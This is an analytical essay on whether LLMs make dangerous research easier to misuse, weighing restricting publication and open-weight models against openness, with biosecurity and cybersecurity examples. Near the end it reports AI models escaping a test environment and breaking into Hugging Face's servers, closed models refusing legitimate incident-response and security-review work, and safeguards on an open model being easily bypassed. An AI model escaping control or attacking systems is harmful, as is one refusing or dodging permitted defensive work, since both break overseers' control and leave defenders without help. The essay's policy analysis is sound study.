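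The researchers who replicated GPT-2 followed the method in OpenAI's paper and adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights but published enough about how to produce them that other researchers could train a similar model if they could pay for the computing.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that staged release works. The delay may have prevented misuse, but GPT-2's text may also have been too poor to be worth misusing. The delay also didn't produce a reliable defense. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably have to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

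Staged release also fails if someone leaks the model. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022, when it first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Supporters of full release argued that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy gives little protection. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accepted that such arguments often hold for software flaws and asked when they hold for other research.

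The harm from publishing a finding depends partly on "counterfactual possession", or whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Software flaws are plentiful and relatively easy to find, so keeping one secret often protects little. Scientific discoveries are usually harder to make independently.

Another scientist might publish the same finding next month, but Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore that possibility, because if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a field that can coordinate. AI researchers partly managed to do so in 2019, when Hugging Face and the developers of Grover followed OpenAI in choosing staged release. But after researchers at Brown released a full-sized copy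 of GPT-2, OpenAI's remaining restraint had little practical effect. A scientist deciding alone has reason to consider both what the whole field should do and whether someone else will publish anyway.

Knowledge helps attackers only if they can absorb and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe divide this into several factors. Attackers have to notice the research and understand it, which depends on their background and on how the authors present it. The paper may contain everything they need, or they may also need equipment, money and further expertise. Research meant for defense may also help attackers, as when a detector's design shows people how to evade it.

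Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. An original insight matters most to highly skilled people who narrowly missed it, while working code matters most to people who could not have written it from the paper.

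Publishing a finding helps defenders only if it tells them something new that they can use. A warning is redundant if a technology has a single obvious misuse that everyone has already seen. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

Software does well on the last two points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its rooms. The only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Nuclear research is worse still, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbors protect themselves from one.

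Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research was often more like research on flaws in locks than research on flaws in software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion covers only security, and openness also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. These benefits can outweigh a net harm to security.

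### How language models change the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe did not consider LLMs as an aid to people reading research, so applying their framework to that use is an inference. An LLM's explanation of a paper changes whether a reader understands it, but does not directly alter what most of their factors depend on. For example, an explanation does not by itself make a vaccine possible, replace anyone's locks or lead criminals to trust each other.

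A common compromise is to publish results without code or easy-to-use tools, which Shevlane and Dafoe note makes the research harder for less capable attackers to apply. If an LLM can write the missing code from the description, withholding it stops fewer attackers than it did in 2020.

Language models have changed people's ability to carry out a finding less, at least in laboratory trials so far. Novices gained more on computer-based problems, often by using answers they did not understand, and that may be enough for misuse.

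LLMs can also make it easier to get the knowledge elsewhere. In Geneva, the concern was that knowledgeable scientists could reconstruct the missing parts of the H5N1 papers. Less knowledgeable people might be able to do so too if an LLM suggested standard methods and found related papers. None of the trials discussed earlier measured this.

Better explanations and easier rediscovery both move the Goldilocks zone toward people with less training, who are far more numerous. The zone gains people who could not have used the finding without the better explanations, and it loses some of the more skilled people, who can now rediscover the finding without the publication.

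### How many misusers withholding stops

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how the two changes pull against each other:

harmful users prevented = *M* × *s* × *e* × (1 − *r*)

*M* is the number of people motivated to misuse a finding, *s* is the share of them who could understand it, and *e* is the share of those who could carry it out. The last term, *r*, is the chance that they would obtain the finding even if its discoverers withheld it. Suppose *M* is 1,000 and *e* is 0.1.

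| Situation | *s* | *r* | Harmful users if published | Harmful users if withheld | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without LLMs | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| LLMs make the finding easier to understand, and somewhat easier to get elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| LLMs make the finding easier to understand, and very easy to get elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The fractions are averages over many findings of the same kind. When LLMs multiply the share who understand by ten, withholding prevents more harmful users than it did without LLMs if *r* is below 0.92, and fewer if *r* is above that. Two people could therefore agree that LLMs have made dangerous research much easier to understand and still disagree about whether to withhold it, because they assume different values of *r*.

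In the last row, withholding achieves almost nothing because nearly all the capable misusers get the finding anyway. Even when the finding is withheld, more of them get it than in either of the other rows, so protection has to come from something other than secrecy.

The model probably overstates the effect of better explanations, because in it newcomers are as good at carrying out a finding as people who understood it unaided. If the original ten people keep their 10 percent chance but the ninety newcomers have only a 2 percent chance, publication would create 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 harmful users, and with *r* at 0.5 withholding would prevent 1.4 of them instead of 5. That is still more than the 0.8 without LLMs, but the difference is much smaller.

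Withholding a finding can also increase the number of motivated people, as Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression implies. Suppose news of the withholding attracts another 200 people. In the last row, 12 capable people would then want the finding and 95 percent of them would get it, which makes 11.4 harmful users, compared with ten if the finding had been published quietly.

Averages can also mislead when one person's misuse could cause a catastrophe, as with a pandemic virus. If each of the 1,000 people succeeds or fails independently, withholding the finding lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63 percent to 18 percent in the first row. In the second row, withholding it stops far more people on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds stays above 99 percent.

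That result depends on people finding the information independently. If *r* is instead the chance of a single leak that reaches everybody, withholding in the second row roughly halves the chance of a catastrophe, since half the time there is no leak. For the worst dangers, the benefit of withholding therefore depends heavily on whether people would rediscover the finding independently or all get it from one leak.

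### The cost to everyone else

Withholding a finding also stops people who would have used it well. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and the same values of *s*, *e* and *r* apply. Withholding would stop 8 of them in the first row, 50 in the second and 5 in the third. In each row, it stops ten beneficial users for every harmful one, so it is worthwhile only if the average harmful user would do more than ten times as much harm as the average beneficial user would do good.

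The condition under which publishing a finding does more harm than good is the same with or without LLMs. If LLMs equally help the people who would use the finding for harm and those who would use it for good, they change how much the decision matters but not which choice is better. They can change which choice is better only by helping one group more than the other, or by changing how much harm or good each person can do.

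LLMs might well help beneficial users and misusers unequally. If most beneficial users are specialists, half of whom already understood the finding, an LLM can at most double the number who understand it, while it multiplies the number of untrained misusers in the example by ten. Publishing would then become relatively more dangerous. But if most beneficial users are also outsiders, such as health workers in countries without a flu laboratory or the unknown scientists Racaniello had in mind, they gain as much from an LLM's explanation as the misusers do.

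The NSABB wanted to give the details only to people with a legitimate need for them. In the model, this raises *r* for beneficial users while keeping it low for everyone else. It works only if someone can tell the groups apart and the recipients keep the details secret, and the scientists in Geneva doubted that anyone could arrange this in time. It would also exclude people who could use a finding in ways nobody had foreseen.

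### When withholding only delays

Most secrets in science are temporary, so withholding a finding usually delays misuse rather than preventing it. Suppose the ten capable misusers in the last row would all act within two years if the finding were published at once, and would all get it after two years if it were withheld. If nothing else changes, the delay only postpones their ten attacks. But if defenders use the time to build something that stops six of the attacks, the delay prevents those six, which is more than permanent withholding prevents in the second row.

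A delay also does less harm than permanent secrecy, because beneficial users get the finding two years late rather than never. The harm is still serious if they needed it during those years, as flu surveillance teams might have. Defenders can use the time well only if someone tells them privately what they are defending against.

The right length for a delay therefore depends on how long a defense takes to build and spread. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in computer security often last only about a month, and he criticized OpenAI for taking several. Yet after nine months OpenAI still had no detector good enough to use on its own. A vaccine for a new virus might take years, and some viruses, such as HIV, still had none when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, more than three decades after HIV was discovered.

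## The argument that faster diffusion calls for more restriction

If LLMs let more people use dangerous research, it can seem obvious that scientists and AI companies should withhold more of it. But faster diffusion does not lead to that conclusion on its own. The full argument has five premises:

1. Some knowledge lets a few people cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill has kept most people who wanted to use that knowledge from doing so.
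3. LLMs supply the skill.
4. Defense cannot keep up.
5. Restriction can hold long enough to be worth its cost.

Four writers supplied most of this argument: Bostrom, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. They disagree about several of its premises. Bostrom, Joy, and Esvelt published their versions before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so the premise about LLMs comes from Amodei.

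### Knowledge that could kill on a large scale

Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could enable mass destruction in the twenty-first century without the resources that twentieth-century weapons needed. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Of the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He worried most about things that copy themselves, because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply.

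Bostrom gave the idea a more exact form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No government could get rid of those materials, and physicists could not keep the secret for long. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

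A technology can be fairly hard to use and still fit this description, if one success does enough damage. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people one year. Most cities would probably survive if such a project could produce one small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably last only a few years if it could produce a disease that can kill billions.

More than a quarter of a century later, Joy's version has not come true. Nobody has caused mass destruction with knowledge alone, and biology still requires a laboratory, materials and practice. Esvelt (2022) wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that scientists did not yet know of any virus that was likely to cause a new pandemic, but he worried that some research programs were looking for such viruses and planned to publish what they found. He estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the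 skills to make a virus once they knew which one to make.

It is unclear how much AI adds to this kind of knowledge. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), scientists showed this year that AI models can design entirely new viruses, although these infect bacteria and not people. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies a laboratory needs. The first premise is therefore plausible if it means that some knowledge would be enough for people who also have a laboratory, which is a weaker claim than Joy's.

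### How many people lack only the skill

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei takes up the point in Joy's essay that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. He thinks the two rarely coincide. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the patience and training. An LLM that gave such a killer the ability to release a plague would remove this accidental protection.

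An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one in a million ordinary people would release a dangerous virus if they could, but only one in ten million virologists would. If only 30,000 virologists are able to, the expected number of people both willing and able is 0.003. If an LLM makes ten million ordinary people able to, that number rises to about 10. The number of capable people grows about 330 times, but the expected number of attackers grows more than 3,000 times, because the newcomers are ten times as likely to want to attack.

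The figure of one in a million is close to Bostrom's. He calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. He argues that human character is so varied that for almost any action, however self-defeating, somebody will choose it. This suggests that such people exist, but it doesn't show whether they are one in a million or one in a billion.

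The historical cases seem at first to count against the premise, because the attackers had scientific training. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the Japanese cult's program the most extensive discovered so far in any non-state group. Its leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, had graduate training in virology. In the other well-known case, Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, apparently mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

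Amodei has a good reply to a similar point about educated terrorists. If only skilled people can carry out an attack, all successful attackers will be skilled, no matter how many unskilled people wanted to do the same. But this also means we can't infer from past attacks whether thousands of unskilled people would attack if they could, or almost none.

Aum's failure is also hard to interpret. The cult killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in Tokyo in 1995, but its biological weapons did not work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but to make biological weapons "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). His remarks support the idea that attackers' lack of skill protects people from biological attacks, at least when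 the skill is practical.

But Aum probably had problems besides a lack of skill. Amodei writes that Endo lacked resources as well as expertise, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on covert programs suggests that secrecy and poor organization also hurt the group. An LLM that supplied expertise would leave those obstacles in place. Secrecy and poor organization may matter less to a single attacker, who has nobody to coordinate but also has less money and labor.

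Some people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to, or may prefer another kind of attack. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and would take months of work. He also notes that mass murderers tend to copy each other. Serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, though no new technology caused the change. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy".

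Another reason for doubt is that earlier warnings were wrong. After Aum's attacks, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No such attack came in that time. The forecasters may have overestimated how many people were willing to attack, or only how easily attackers could succeed.

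Amodei replies that a rare motive "only has to materialize once", and that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, will spend a long time preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years. War on the Rocks also reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Someone who asks for such help may never attempt an attack, though, and a legitimate researcher might also hide their country if Anthropic did not offer its service there.

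The argument depends most on its least supported claim, that a substantial number of people would release a virus if they had the skill. Experimenters can measure whether LLMs improve people's skills, and past epidemics show how quickly defenses arrive. But no experiment can count the people who would attack, and Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make anthrax or other biological weapons and spread them through the air. If there are almost no such people, even an LLM that taught perfectly would produce almost no attackers, but if there are thousands, a modest improvement in their skills could be disastrous.

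### Whether LLMs supply the skill

According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that LLMs were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. He worries less about a model giving out a recipe than about it patiently helping someone troubleshoot for weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone who doesn't understand computers.

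Demonstrations of the danger are more dramatic than informative. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a 2023 briefing for officials next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that someone could, in principle, combine into something that causes a pandemic, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. But Casagrande had the training to recognize a good answer, which a beginner lacks, and nobody compared the chatbot with a search engine.

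The Hong trial is a closer test of Amodei's technical-support account, because its novices had eight weeks of help from LLMs from about the same time as his figures. The LLM group did no better at completing the core tasks. The 95 percent interval includes a doubling of the success rate, but a tripling lies just outside it. Amodei's figures could still be right for planning or for people with more training, and newer models give better laboratory advice.

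LLMs might also create attackers by encouraging more people to try. In the same trial, people with LLMs started more tasks, even though most of them failed to finish. If lack of confidence stops would-be attackers before lack of skill does, measuring success among recruited and paid participants would miss part of the effect. But people who start and fail may be easier for the police to catch, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

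Skill was spreading before LLMs, too. Esvelt cites an estimate that other laboratories reproduce a typical biotechnology advance from a leading laboratory within one year and adapt it to new uses within three. By the same estimate, undergraduates can reproduce it after about five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13. If LLMs cut the last figure to six, high-school students would have the technique six or seven years earlier than they would have had it anyway.

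Esvelt thinks that thousands of people already have the skill to make a virus and lack only the knowledge of which one to make, so his version of the argument doesn't depend on LLMs. Amodei worries about the far larger number who lack that skill, which includes key steps and practical know-how that he says a Google search can't supply. What virologists publish matters most if Esvelt is right, whereas the main concern on Amodei's view is what LLMs will help people do.

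### Patching software and vaccinating people

Automatic updates can carry a software fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine has to go through clinical trials and manufacturing, and then someone has to give each dose to a person who may refuse it. Meanwhile, the virus spreads on its own. In a July 2026 post on open-weight models, Amodei called defense against a pandemic virus a multi-year task even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

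Timing matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. Esvelt notes that the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected more than 26 percent of the world's population within 100 days. An outbreak that doubles every week grows by a factor of about 20,000 in 100 days. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was far faster than any earlier vaccine, but far too slow to stop an outbreak like Omicron.

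A deliberate outbreak could also be harder to stop than a natural one, because an attacker would look for weak spots in our defenses. "Nature is not trying to kill us," Esvelt told 80,000 Hours. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he repeats a saying from computer security that any system vulnerable to accidents is helpless against deliberate attack. Vaccines and isolation saved many lives in the COVID-19 pandemic even though they did not stop it, so "helpless" is too strong.

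Amodei thinks that defenders have a better chance in computer security, if they invest enough, and that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on a large scale. Software still has a version of the problem, because some owners never install updates and hospitals or factories may run equipment that is hard to replace.

The best reason to doubt the premise is that some biological defenses work even when no one knows which virus is coming. Esvelt recommends reliable respirators for essential workers, routine genetic sequencing to detect anything that spreads exponentially, and overhead lights that kill more than 90 percent of germs in the air and on surfaces within seconds. He thinks these measures together could protect whole countries for a tiny fraction of their defense budgets. AI may also help. The commission behind the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*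 wants the US to use AI to monitor and diagnose disease and develop treatments, but also warns that AI makes attacks easier.

These defenses help only if governments build them in advance, and Amodei advises against expecting too much of them. Joy was more pessimistic and thought any defense against the new technologies would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat. He was thinking of proposals such as a swarm of tiny machines that would hunt down other tiny machines, and his objection hardly applies to respirators and lights. Biological defense is probably behind for now, but the evidence doesn't show that it has to stay behind.

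### Whether a delay is worth its cost

A delay helps mainly if defenders use the time. Restriction is therefore most valuable when defenders need several years to prepare and can be ready by the end of that time. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* assumes that they are in this position.

Esvelt has followed this advice himself. He thought of CRISPR-based gene drives in 2013 and told nobody until he was confident that the technology favored defense. A gene drive takes many generations to spread, anyone who sequences the organism can detect it, and a second gene drive can overwrite the first. His laboratory reported its first experiment only because the overwriting had worked. He needed no treaty or committee to delay disclosure, but a scientist acting alone can withhold an idea only until someone else discovers it.

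Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap" because other researchers can rediscover whatever the first ones hide. He imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, and the physicist who discovers this has to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. Bostrom would prefer researchers and funders to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first.

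Another of Bostrom's arguments implies that weak restrictions do little against the worst dangers. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six powers of ten, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in only 0.3 / 6 to 0.3 / 3 of the cases, or 5 to 10 percent, which matches his estimate. By the same arithmetic, a restriction that stopped 99 percent of attackers would prevent devastation in a third to two-thirds of the cases. For smaller attacks, though, halving the number of attackers would prevent about half of the deaths.

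Esvelt gives a rough estimate of the harm from research that aims to identify viruses capable of causing pandemics. He reports that nature probably contains more than 100 such viruses for every severe pandemic in a typical century. A given virus therefore has at most about a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic naturally in a century, or 0.01 percent in a year. He puts the chance that someone would deliberately release an identified virus at 1 percent a year. This is 100 times the natural risk, so he concludes that the research would kill 100 people for every person it might save.

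The calculation favors the research by assuming that identifying a virus would always prevent it from spreading naturally. But the result depends on the 1 percent estimate, which Esvelt calls conservative and bases on Endo and a few other historical figures. If the true chance were 0.01 percent a year, the expected deaths on each side would be equal. Nobody has good evidence about whether the estimate is 100 times too high, because the true chance depends on how many people are both willing and able to attack.

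Joy's precedent for restriction was biological weapons. He argued that the United States gave them up unilaterally because it realized that they would be hard to create but easy for others to copy. Many countries then signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but one of them, the Soviet Union, went on to run a huge secret program. Joy expected that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with commercial uses, and that it would reduce people's privacy. How well a restriction holds also depends on what it covers, since a paper, a chatbot's answer and a model's weights can leak in different ways.

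### What would follow if the premises were true

Even if all five premises are true, they give reason to restrict only a narrow class of findings and AI capabilities. A finding belongs in that class if it could help a few people cause mass harm, if they could not easily get it elsewhere, and if defenders would need time to prepare. Almost no published research meets the first condition.

Three of the argument's main proponents reject broad limits on research. Bostrom says that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but thinks it sensible to avoid a few especially dangerous directions. Amodei considers Joy too pessimistic and doesn't think that giving up whole areas of technology is the answer. He wants AI companies to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, and his July post calls for mandatory safety testing of the most capable models,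 both open and closed. He also says he opposes a ban on open-weight models.

Esvelt wants a treaty, modeled on the nuclear test ban, that would stop scientists from doing and publishing the handful of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He argues that this would not slow work on vaccines or antiviral drugs. Some of his other proposals would affect more people. For example, he suggests that governments could stop researchers from sharing the complete genetic sequences of new viruses, which could inconvenience scientists who have no interest in pandemics.

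Restricting materials may protect people while hindering the spread of knowledge less than restricting research would. In January, Amodei pointed out that no federal rule required American companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. By November the US had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Rules like these can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from a journal, a colleague or a chatbot.

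A RAND strategy, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that limits on information and materials may stop individuals with few resources but not well-funded groups. It recommends that companies and governments also share signs of misuse, because an attacker who buys from several suppliers and asks several AI models may look suspicious only to someone who sees the whole pattern. Bostrom goes much further, arguing that if technology made mass destruction easy, society would generally be able to survive only by keeping everyone under constant surveillance. He leaves open whether such surveillance would be worth its dangers.

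People who favor narrow restrictions have to say which research the restrictions should cover, but a detailed list could tell attackers where to look. Esvelt therefore proposes two general questions for biologists: could the research allow genetic material to spread exponentially across much of the world, and could it make something that already spreads that way more harmful? A funder can ask both about a planned experiment. These tests are harder to apply to a general-purpose LLM, because its developer has to decide in advance how it should respond to millions of questions, most of them from people with ordinary reasons for asking.

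## The argument that faster diffusion calls for more openness

Supporters of openness, like supporters of restriction, can argue from the faster spread of research knowledge. If LLMs let more people put research to good use, withholding a finding or a model deprives more people of its benefits. But the number of people who could misuse it may grow just as fast, so this argument alone doesn't show that openness is better.

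The case for openness needs at least one further claim. Its supporters make four: that many releases add little risk, that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, that closed models give a few companies too much control over knowledge, and that scientists cannot do some research without a model's weights. These claims are mainly about AI models rather than papers, and each could be true even if the others were false.

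### How much risk a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. An analyst names a specific threat and works out how serious it would be without the model, given existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse and asks how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

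Marginal risk can be small even when uplift is large. Suppose 5 in 100 beginners can do a dangerous task with a search engine, and 17 in 100 can do it with any of several models that are already free to download. A new open-weight model that is only as good as those gives beginners an uplift of 12 percentage points over search, but releasing it adds almost no risk.

This reasoning holds only if attackers would use the alternatives. A closed model may be just as capable, but its developer can block requests, close accounts and keep records. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that fear of exposure had helped keep attackers away from the best models. In his view, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, removed that fear. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026)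 found that simple tricks usually got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model but not Claude's. If these accounts are right, an open model can add risk even when equally capable closed ones exist.

Judging releases one at a time can also hide a large change, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose 5 percent of attempts succeed at first, and each of ten releases raises the odds of success by a fifth. No single release adds more than about three percentage points, but after all ten the success rate is about 25 percent. An analyst who compared each model only with the previous one might have approved every release.

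Yet a developer who holds back the tenth model prevents only the last three points, because people already have the other nine. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for a developer deciding alone. A government that sets one rule for all ten models is deciding about the full 20 points, much as Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to choose a policy for their whole field. It could compare every model with the same fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine, and set a limit on total risk in advance. Amazon's trial of weapons planning used a search-only group as its baseline.

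### Models for defenders

The most prominent recent case for openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to American policymakers dated July 24, 2026. Its signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered copies are hard to trace.

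The list of signatories grew quickly. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* counts 25 companies on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir, while Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* counts 35. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 signatories by August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, joined after the first signatories. Anthropic is not on the list.

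Much of the letter is about getting cheap AI into factories, hospitals and classrooms, which spreads a tool rather than research knowledge. The part about defense is more relevant here because it concerns who can apply what researchers know about attacks.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models for anyone to download, had supplied the best example for that part eight days before the letter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system broke into some of the company's servers in July. Staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company.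 They finished in hours what would usually take days.

According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Brookings also quotes a later Hugging Face post naming Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

The newsletter The Batch reports a similar experience in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. A team asked two closed models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model.

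These cases are good evidence that filters on closed models can block legitimate defense. They are weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because a developer could instead check who the defenders are and lift the filters for them. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

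Vetted access does not easily provide what that advice recommends. A small company that discovers an intrusion on a weekend may not be on anyone's list of trusted defenders, and even if it is, it may not want to send its passwords to another company.

Amodei published Anthropic's reply three days after the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example because defenses there take years to build. He wanted tests before release to settle the question.

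The letter's comparison with open-source software supports Amodei on one point. Users of open-source software have good reason to install a fix for a flaw, because the flaw puts them at risk. But if someone develops a better safeguard for an open-weight model, the people it is meant to stop can keep using the old copy. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that people can fix flaws that are visible. This is true for a business that wants its model to be secure, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to misuse the model.

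### Who profits from each position

Both sides have money at stake. NDTV points out that every downloaded model needs a chip to run on, and that Nvidia sells most of the chips. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and hurts rivals that charge for theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models. OpenAI and Google could sign the letter and still keep their models closed, because it does not commit anyone to publishing weights.

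David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei denies this and opposes a ban on open-weight models. He says that preventing American businesses from using these models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

Amodei's position could still keep the most capable open models off the market. He praises open models without dangerous capabilities and wants mandatory tests for the rest, but he does not say what should happen to one that fails. If nobody may release it, the policy would in effect ban open models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic has also been less neutral elsewhere. Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models are riskier, but Cybernews quotes Guillaume Princen, the company's head of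 international business, as saying that they carry "more risk by definition".

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi finds important arguments for openness but thinks interests largely drive the debate. An interested party can still be right, so it makes sense to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain, but there is little of it. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 examines a competitor's product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities in September, but testing what a model can do does not show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from that model.

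### Who decides what people can learn

If LLMs become the main way people find and understand research, the companies that run them will influence what everyone else can learn. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. But *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), on which she was lead author, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that developers could pursue many of the benefits of open release in other ways.

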